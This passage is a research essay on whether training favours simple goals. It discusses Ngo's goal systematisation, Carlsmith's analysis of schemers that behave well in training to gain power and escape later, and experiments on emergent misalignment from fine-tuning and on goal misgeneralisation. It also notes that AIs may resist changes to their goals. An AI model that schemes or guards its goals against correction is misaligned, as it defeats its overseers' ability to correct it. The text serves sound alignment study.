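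Ngo counts a goal about squiggles as much shorter than one about dogs. But an agent that lives among dogs needs to know about fur and barking anyway to predict what dogs will do, and it would still need that knowledge if it gave up a goal about dogs. So if the pressure is to save storage, the relevant length seems to be K(goal | world model), and by that measure a goal about dogs may be hardly longer than one about squiggles. Ngo's argument requires a pressure on the full length, including the parts that the agent's beliefs already use.

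### Replacement

Ngo answered the charge of mere recoding by arguing that some old goals have no translation that is both short and faithful. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the earth and then learned that the earth is round could keep the goal only by representing a world where the earth is flat, the laws of physics are different and the photographs from space are fake. The goal would, in effect, have to contain most of the old ontology.

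Ngo expects the person to adopt a neighbouring goal that is short to describe in the new ontology, such as going into space, reaching the poles or extending the limits of exploration. Many old goals could lead to the same new one, so we couldn't recover the old goal by translating the new one back.

He thinks the same applies, less strongly, to concepts that become messy. Someone may have a goal about air and then learn that air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. They have to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts, or the same mixture at a very different pressure. A separate answer for each case would make the goal long, so they may switch to a goal about gases in general. If "gas" turns out to be messy too, they may switch again.

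In these examples, it can be hard to distinguish replacing a goal from completing it. The explorer's old goal doesn't determine whether to go into space or to the poles, so choosing one completes the goal. Switching from air to gas replaces the goal if the old one already determined what to do. A person who wanted to preserve the air in a valley would have refused to let someone replace it with helium. If they agree to this after learning chemistry, although helium is no better for anything else they want, they have changed their goal. Evidence for replacement therefore has to come from situations where the old goal determined a choice and the agent now chooses differently. To support Ngo's argument, the new goal must also be shorter than the old one in the same description language.

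The even-number commenter also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Ngo replied that the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. A highly intelligent agent could keep a very complicated goal, but he thinks few would.

He gives two reasons to expect the same pressure on goals as on beliefs. First, the boundary between them is unclear, since wanting something is close to believing that it would be good. Second, an agent pursuing its goals hard will keep coming across cases that its concepts don't cover. Its concepts will grow without limit if it decides each case arbitrarily, and if it looks for principles instead, it is already systematising its goals.

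The need to handle new cases is a good reason to adopt a principle, but not to drop old exceptions. The agent with 1,000 verdicts can apply its 100-bit principle to every new situation and still keep its list of 40 exceptions. The list takes up 50 bytes, a negligible amount of storage for a large AI system.

The agent also has a reason to keep the list, because dropping it would lead to outcomes the agent now considers worse. Ngo raised this objection himself and found it compelling. By default, an AI won't want its goals to change much, and it may even give up some intelligence to preserve them. This objection doesn't weaken as AI systems become more capable, unlike the hope that developers will prevent the drift. But it applies only to an agent that can recognise and influence changes to its goals, and a system early in training may be able to do neither.

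### Merging

An agent's goals can seem to merge when it has only found a convenient way to summarise them. In a discussion of value systematisation, a commenter described someone who cares about two people, Alice and Bob. When this person thinks about the politics of whole countries, it is easier to use a general value such as "I like people" and work for a stronger economy. In the commenter's view, an ideal agent would keep treating the general value as a means of helping Alice and Bob, but people forget this and over time come to care about everyone for their own sake.

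Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect world model would keep the general value as a means. He thinks people's old values change partly through forgetting, but mainly because they were never well defined. He compares this with the idea that animals are well suited to their surroundings, which was vague until Darwin's theory changed what people meant by it. Someone with rules against lying and causing harm may likewise have no settled way to decide what counts as a lie, or which rule to follow when the two conflict, until a broader value supplies the answers.

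We could tell a summary from a real merger by offering the person a choice in which Alice loses something and two strangers each gain more than she loses. Someone who still cares only about Alice and Bob will refuse, while someone who now values all people equally will accept. The test shows which values guide the choice, but the number of goals before and after still depends on how we count them.

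Conflicts between values may not require merging them. People often follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, and they can also add a special case so that one rule wins in a certain kind of situation. A commenter compared this with how chess players improve. Beginners learn a fixed value for each piece. As players get stronger, they learn more and more exceptions, such as that rooks tend to work better with bishops than with knights, while queens tend to work better with knights. If moral judgement is a skill of this kind, experience should make a person's values more detailed.

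tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, offers a reason why human values in particular may be hard to merge. A single human value isn't one concept, one plan or one piece of brain matter, but is spread across much of a person's mind. Someone who sees an old friend may feel a rush of warmth, yet the feeling can fade quickly if their old ways of being together have become unfamiliar. Replacing "I value this friendship" with a broader principle would leave out the habits that made the friendship work. tsvibt allows that a mind with a cleaner design might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking, so the difficulty may not apply to every AI.

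Better reasoning can also add goals. One commenter pointed out that more intelligent agents think about things that less intelligent ones can't represent. A dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a person more complex goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. If an agent with 10 goals of 100 bits each learns to store each one in 60 bits, but also acquires 20 new goals of 60 bits each, the total rises from 1,000 bits to 1,800.

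The even-number commenter considered the possible reply that finer concepts make new short goals available. But finer concepts should make new long goals available just as easily, so this reply gives no reason to expect the total to fall.

The comparison between species is weak evidence about what happens when one agent improves, because evolution gave dogs and people different innate drives as well as different abilities. Tao's theorems may also be steps towards a short goal, such as understanding mathematics. A better test would follow the same agent over time and count only what it wants for its own sake. The even-number commenter tried this informally and reported that each time they became wiser, they felt more deeply how complicated the things they cared about were. Ngo, by contrast, reported that his mind often tries hard to simplify his moral goals. Two people's impressions of themselves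 can't settle the question, but they suggest that reasoning doesn't affect everyone's goals in the same way.

In later work, Ngo has moved away from describing agents as having a single goal at the top. He distinguishes centralised agents from distributed ones, whose parts are more independent. He considers centralised agents more efficient and distributed agents more robust, and hopes to describe an agent that is both, though he has no formal definition yet. The parts of a distributed agent could cooperate despite having different goals if, for example, each valued honesty. He compares this to small towns where shopkeepers leave out goods with a box for the money and trust strangers to pay. He argues that even parts with identical goals might fail to cooperate if none could be sure what the others' goals were.

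## A language model: what a goal costs in parameters

If training pushes an AI towards shorter goals, as Ngo suggested, a shorter goal must save something that affects the result of training. In a language model, it most likely saves parameters. A parameter that isn't needed for the goal can be used for something else, which may raise the model's score. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that training favours simplicity.

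Carlsmith uses "schemers" for AI systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. Many long-term goals could motivate scheming, whereas a system that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training favours simple goals, it therefore has more candidates among the goals that lead to scheming. How much this matters depends on what "simple" means and on how many parameters a simpler goal saves.

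### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith distinguishes three uses of the word:

- Rewriting simplicity is the shortness of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python.
- Parameter simplicity is how few parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm.
- Trivial simplicity just means being likely beforehand.

Rewriting simplicity depends on the programming language and assumes that the network's algorithm has a shorter description than the network itself. Parameter simplicity avoids both problems, but Carlsmith leaves open how to measure it. A single parameter often takes part in many computations, so it may be unclear which computation it should count toward.

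Trivial simplicity is easy to mistake for the other two kinds. The exact positions of gas molecules in a box usually take longer to describe when the molecules are spread evenly than when they are gathered in a corner, but the even arrangement may seem simpler because it takes less work to produce. Similarly, if schemers' goals are common among possible goals, training may need fewer adjustments to arrive at one, but any particular one may still take long to describe.

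Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who reject most arguments for expecting schemers, make a similar criticism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If a description language gives short codes to likely hypotheses, calling a hypothesis simple is another way of calling it likely. In that case, we can't infer which goals are likely from our intuitions about which ones are simple.

There is some evidence of a bias that isn't trivial. Carlsmith cites work by the researcher Chris Mingard suggesting that networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions even before training. A theoretical result, the Levin bound, predicts something similar. If p(f) is the probability that random parameters compute the function f, then

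p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where c doesn't depend on f. Ten more bits in K(f) lower this ceiling about a thousandfold, but a simple function can still be improbable, since the bound is only a ceiling. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is nearly empty, because we can always give short codes to whatever a distribution makes likely. He finds the experiments more interesting because they measured simplicity separately, with a method based on data compression.

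A bias towards simple functions might not extend to goals. Simple theories often predict well because many patterns in the world are simple, and a model's beliefs have to match those patterns. Carlsmith notes that there is no "true goal" for a model's goal to match unless there are objective moral truths.

### Whether a network has a place for its goal

Carlsmith attributes a simple way of comparing models to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who divides a model into three parts and adds up their complexities:

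complexity of the model ≈ world model + optimiser + goal

Hubinger assumes that the models being compared have the same world model and the same optimiser, which is the part that searches for ways to achieve the goal. They differ only in the contents of a "goal slot". If one goal takes 100 parameters and another takes 1,000, the models differ by 900 parameters, however large the other parts are.

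In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that the other parts would be equal. A schemer has to work out that good performance will serve its goal and watch for chances to escape, which may take extra parameters as well as time. Carlsmith guesses that this reasoning uses substantially more resources than a simpler goal saves. He also considers that a model may have no separate goal, only a tangle of rules of thumb, habits of attention and impulses.

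Belrose and Pope think we should expect such a tangle because goal slots take a lot of capacity. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a system ready to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. A system that does only one task can drop that information and take shortcuts. For example, a network trained to choose chess moves without search may have nothing that corresponds to the line in a minimax program that defines the winning condition.

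They use "goal realism" for the view that an AI's goal explains its behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that the AI learns many habits, each triggered by certain situations, and that people describe these habits as a goal if that summarises them well.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital program that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This program has an explicit objective. But they expect that if it considers more plans, it will end up with absurd ones that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits. If they are right, even a complete description of an objective inside a system can poorly describe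 what the system pursues.

Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. A person buys a flight to New York because they want to be there and can see how the flight will get them there. An AI that plans in this way would have a goal in more than a reductionist's sense. Hubinger's sum suits such an agent, but its last term may have no definite value for a bundle of habits.

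### A million parameters for honesty

Suppose that a model does have a goal slot and has to store a whole concept there, such as honesty. Carlsmith estimates the cost from language models like GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The cost per concept is then at most

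10^12 × 0.01 ÷ 10^4 = 10^6

or a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, it would save 999,999, about a millionth of the model.

Carlsmith regards this as a conservative estimate of the maximum, but the calculation limits only the average number of parameters per concept. Honesty could take twenty times the average, although even 20 million parameters would be just 0.002% of the model. The 1% is also assumed rather than measured. And since honesty has much in common with concepts such as truth and belief, the number of parameters it takes depends on whether we count the ones they share.

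A more important objection, which Carlsmith raises himself, is that the schemer needs the concept too. An AI that pretends to be honest has to know what honesty is. What matters is therefore K(goal | W), the extra cost of the goal for a model that already has a good world model, W. By Shen's rule for describing two things together,

K(W, goal) ≈ K(W) + K(goal | W)

The concept of honesty is already in W, so it counts once, whether the model pursues honesty or only imitates it.

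### Fifty parameters for a pointer

The goal slot could then contain just a pointer to the concept, like the diamond maximiser's category number. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect, impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but he sees no obvious reason why a model that has both concepts should need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

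Pointers to complex concepts would be longer if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simple ones first. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is number 125,355. In binary, these numbers have 4 and 17 digits, so the pointers differ by only 13 bits, while the concepts differ by 9,977 parameters. The difference in pointer length also depends on the order of the list, because if the most-used concepts came first, a complex but common concept would have a short pointer.

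Carlsmith estimates the most parameters that a model could save by having a schemer's goal. He supposes that the model has 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit code is enough to pick out any one of them, so an efficient set of codes averages at most 50 bits. He then assumes that each bit takes one parameter, and that the simplest goal that scores well without scheming has a code of about average length. A schemer's goal could then save at most 50 parameters, or one in every 20 billion in a trillion-parameter model.

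The number of concepts hardly matters, since picking one out of a million takes only 20 bits. A model with a trillion parameters couldn't store 10^15 concepts separately anyway, so it would have to build most of them out of others.

The other assumptions are less secure. To turn a concept into a goal, training has to make the rest of the network act on it, which may be nothing like writing an address in a slot. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on the pointer model, and says we know even less about how many parameters it takes to use a concept as a goal than about how many it takes to represent it.

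### When a small saving matters

Saving fifty parameters out of a trillion is negligible if the only benefit of a shorter goal is the space it frees. But if training picks models at random, and each extra bit halves a model's chance of being picked, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is 2^50 times as likely. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to imagine training in roughly this way, with probability in proportion to simplicity, though Carlsmith doesn't take this for granted himself. The effect of a shorter goal therefore depends on how strongly training favours each saving, as well as on the number of parameters saved.

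If training favoured short goals this strongly, it might produce goals that have nothing to do with the training tasks. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of the world. The model might then want hydrogen even if it was trained only to collect gold coins. He is sceptical of such predictions. Someone could reply that training makes relevant concepts easier to point at, but this would also favour the goal the designers intended.

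Belrose and Pope use a parody to argue that simplicity arguments of this kind also support a false conclusion. A network that memorises its training examples can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same output. By the schemer argument, training should tend to produce this network rather than one that learns the general pattern. But networks usually generalise. Belrose and Pope mention one that was trained on 992 four-digit addition problems and could also solve new ones.

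Carlsmith replied that the memorising network doesn't seem simple, because it has to fit the data in one region and switch to a different function outside it. Belrose and Pope argue similarly that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Both replies assume that switching between two kinds of behaviour adds substantial complexity, and experiments on language models have tested this in a simpler case.

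### Bad advice about medicine only

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict it. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models learn such a general lesson from such narrow data.

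Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "give bad advice about medicine", and a general rule, "give bad answers to everything". The model learned something close to the general rule.

When the researchers added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned if a sixth of the examples were bad, and it learned neither rule well if the share was smaller. To get the narrow rule, they had to directly penalise changes outside medicine. They had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as similar questions on other subjects, such as finance, with good and bad answers. During fine-tuning, they added to the training loss the KL divergence between the model's predictions on these texts and those of the original model.

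| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

With a weaker penalty, some models seemed to have learned the narrow rule, but they gave misaligned answers to general questions when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general rule too weakly for it to show before the scaling. For the comparisons that follow, the researchers used only models in which scaling up these changes did not produce misaligned answers to general questions.

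They compared the two rules in three kinds of change to a single layer of the model. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the hidden state. The other two were adapters, which leave the model's original parameters unchanged and add the product of two narrow matrices to a large one. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix contains 25 million numbers. For a matrix of that size, an adapter of rank 1 adds 10,000 parameters, and one of rank 32 adds 320,000.

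A steering vector of a few thousand numbers is enough to make a helpful model broadly harmful, given everything else the model has learned. That number is far more than Carlsmith's 50 and far less than his million. But a steering vector can also encode the narrow rule, so the number of parameters doesn't explain why training tends to produce the general one.

### Efficiency and stability

The researchers therefore measured how large the changes had to be. The norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. They multiplied each trained change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each norm. A solution is more efficient if its loss is lower at a given norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

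Efficiency in this sense is relative to the original model, just as K(x | y) is relative to y. The general solution also moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original ones, even on medical questions. A small change to the parameters may have such a large effect because the original model already strongly represents harmful behaviour. For a model without that representation, the general rule might not be efficient.

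To measure stability, the researchers replaced a trained change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the norm stays the same. With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ contains 0.8 of the original change and 0.6 of the noise. At every noise level and for all three kinds of change, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

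They also took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The models went back to the general rule and became broadly misaligned again.

In the other experiments, the penalty put the narrow solution at a disadvantage when losses were compared, because it made that solution do more than fit the medical data. This last experiment partly answers that objection. Once the penalty was gone, training could have improved the narrow solution, but it moved to the general one instead. Training may still have missed a better narrow solution.

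### The cost of a condition

The narrow rule is the general rule with a condition, "if the question is about medicine". By Carlsmith's reasoning, the condition should add little complexity, since the model already has a concept of medicine. Without the penalty, the condition also doesn't help, because all the training questions are about medicine. Even a little extra complexity could therefore be enough for training to favor the general rule. But the general rule also fitted the medical examples better, so complexity was not the only difference between the two.

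One of the researchers suggested that the narrow rule pays for its misfires. The training loss for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a confident mistake is very costly. Suppose that the general rule always gives the bad word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. The narrow rule gives it 0.6 when the condition works, which is 95% of the time, and 0.001 when the condition fails. Its average loss is

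0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 9.97 ≈ 1.20 bits

The narrow rule gives the bad word a higher average probability, 0.57, but has the greater loss. Rare failures account for about 40% of that loss.

A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that in doubtful cases the model could treat the question as medical without becoming harmful in general. This objection is serious if the condition has to fail 5% of the time, but failures can be much rarer if each one adds enough loss. The researcher presented the idea as a possibility the team had not yet tested. If it is right, the narrow model's extra loss should come from a few examples with very high losses.

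Readers proposed other explanations. Training may reach a good version of a simple rule sooner than a good version of a conditional one. One reader had found it easier to change a model's personality than to teach it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password. To adopt a new personality, the model doesn't have to learn which inputs call for which behaviour. The same reader pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in response to a short instruction asking for subtle misalignment. The model trained on that advice may have learned something like the instruction, which would be a short description of all 6,000 examples.

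Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps, to look for solutions with less broad misalignment. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. With 320 test questions, the largest alignment difference in such a pair was about 1.5 points out of 100. With the 24 questions from earlier research, it was about 16 points, but it shrank steadily as the researchers added questions, so most of it was probably noise.

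In most runs, a lower loss on the narrow data went with more misalignment elsewhere. This agrees with the medical experiment, but the search over schedules covered only one model and one dataset, and none of the schedules penalised changes outside finance. The result suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to find the narrow rule, but it can't show that the rule is rare among possible solutions.

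### Is a general disposition a goal?

A model that gives a harmful answer to every question needn't be pursuing any outcome. We could test whether it is by asking questions, such as how to make a dangerous chemical, to which a correct answer would do more harm than a false one. A model with the goal of causing harm should answer these correctly, while a model that had only learned to give bad advice might get them wrong.

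Some of the results suggest that fine-tuning can weaken good behaviour without adding a new goal. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to give a model a harmful goal, so further training may instead overwrite some of what the model learned in its safety training.

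Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the misalignment fades as prompts become less like the fine-tuning data. For each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they measured the distance between the original model's hidden state and its average hidden state on the fine-tuning data. Another AI model then rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and the evil rating averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the rating always fell as distance grew. For the original models, it was −0.07.

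These figures probably overstate how well we could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation. Still, a model with a general goal of causing harm should act on it wherever it can, not mainly when a question resembles its training data.

Misalignment also depended on the form of the data. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

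*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned on different data arrive at the same direction in the hidden state, which would fit the idea of a single pointer to harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues found that this depends on the datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

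Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. But that average covers four models, whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the contrast is less clear than it first appears.

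Soligo has responded to doubts about emergent misalignment by saying that the dispute seems to be about definitions. She and her colleagues define domains by subject, so if a model trained on medical advice gives harmful answers to non-medical questions, they count its misalignment as broad. By that definition, misalignment can be broad and still weaken as questions get further from the training data.

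The evidence that misalignment is easy to undo also calls for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in response length. After the researchers corrected for length, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

A goal reductionist can only ask how well "cause harm" summarises the model's answers. That summary is short, but according to Li and colleagues' results, an accurate one would also have to mention the subject and format of the training data. The goal people see in such a model may be simple partly because they have left out these conditions.

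### Complexity as a volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a geometric measure that takes account of how precisely training has to set the parameters, which their number and norm do not. For a particular setting of the parameters, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that are worse by less than ε. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC.

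Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its shortfall from the best performance is a² + b². The settings with a shortfall below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ is 1. If the shortfall is only a², b can take any value and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. In this example, each parameter that has to be exact adds 1/2 to λ, and an unused one adds nothing.

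λ is also the number of extra bits it takes to pick out the acceptable settings each time we halve ε, because doing so shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, applied the LLC to agents that learn from rewards. They studied an idealised learner that starts with a probability for every setting of the parameters and updates these as it sees more games. After n games, it favours regions of settings with a low value of

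nG + λ log n

where G is the regret, the amount by which the average reward falls short of the best possible. Because n grows faster than log n, a simple policy with high regret can win at first and lose to a more complex one later. If the policies differ by 98 in λ and by 0.1 in regret, the change comes when n/log n is 980, at about 8,900 games.

Elliott and colleagues then trained ordinary neural networks to see whether they would follow the same pattern. A mouse had to find cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. In some games the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The mouse's policy went through three phases, with sudden changes between them:

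| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal chance, wherever it is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 networks, and the estimates varied widely in the later phases, with a standard deviation of 85 in the third. If every parameter added 1/2 to the estimate, as in the example with a and b, the three policies would need about 57, 252 and 657 parameters set to exact values.

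If the designers stopped training in phase 2, the mouse would seem to want the corner instead of the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal in this way because that policy is simpler, even when the right policy would get more reward. They also speculate that an agent trained on many tasks might learn to acquire resources in all of them if that takes a simpler policy than handling each task separately.

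More training eventually overcame the mouse's simpler policy, because the cheese was sometimes elsewhere. Training the language model on more bad medical advice wouldn't have the same effect, because the general rule was more stable than the narrow one and fit the data better.

The theory doesn't yet establish that gradient descent behaves like the idealised learner. The main theorem also requires a condition that holds when actions have predictable results, as they do on the grid, but can fail when the results depend on chance.

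Even if the theory extends to language models, the LLC does not measure the goal's length. "Reach the corner" and "reach the cheese" are about equally short, but the second requires a more complex policy because the mouse has to respond to where the cheese is. In the later part of phase 3, the LLC estimates gradually fell although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, because training had simplified how the same cheese-seeking policy was stored.
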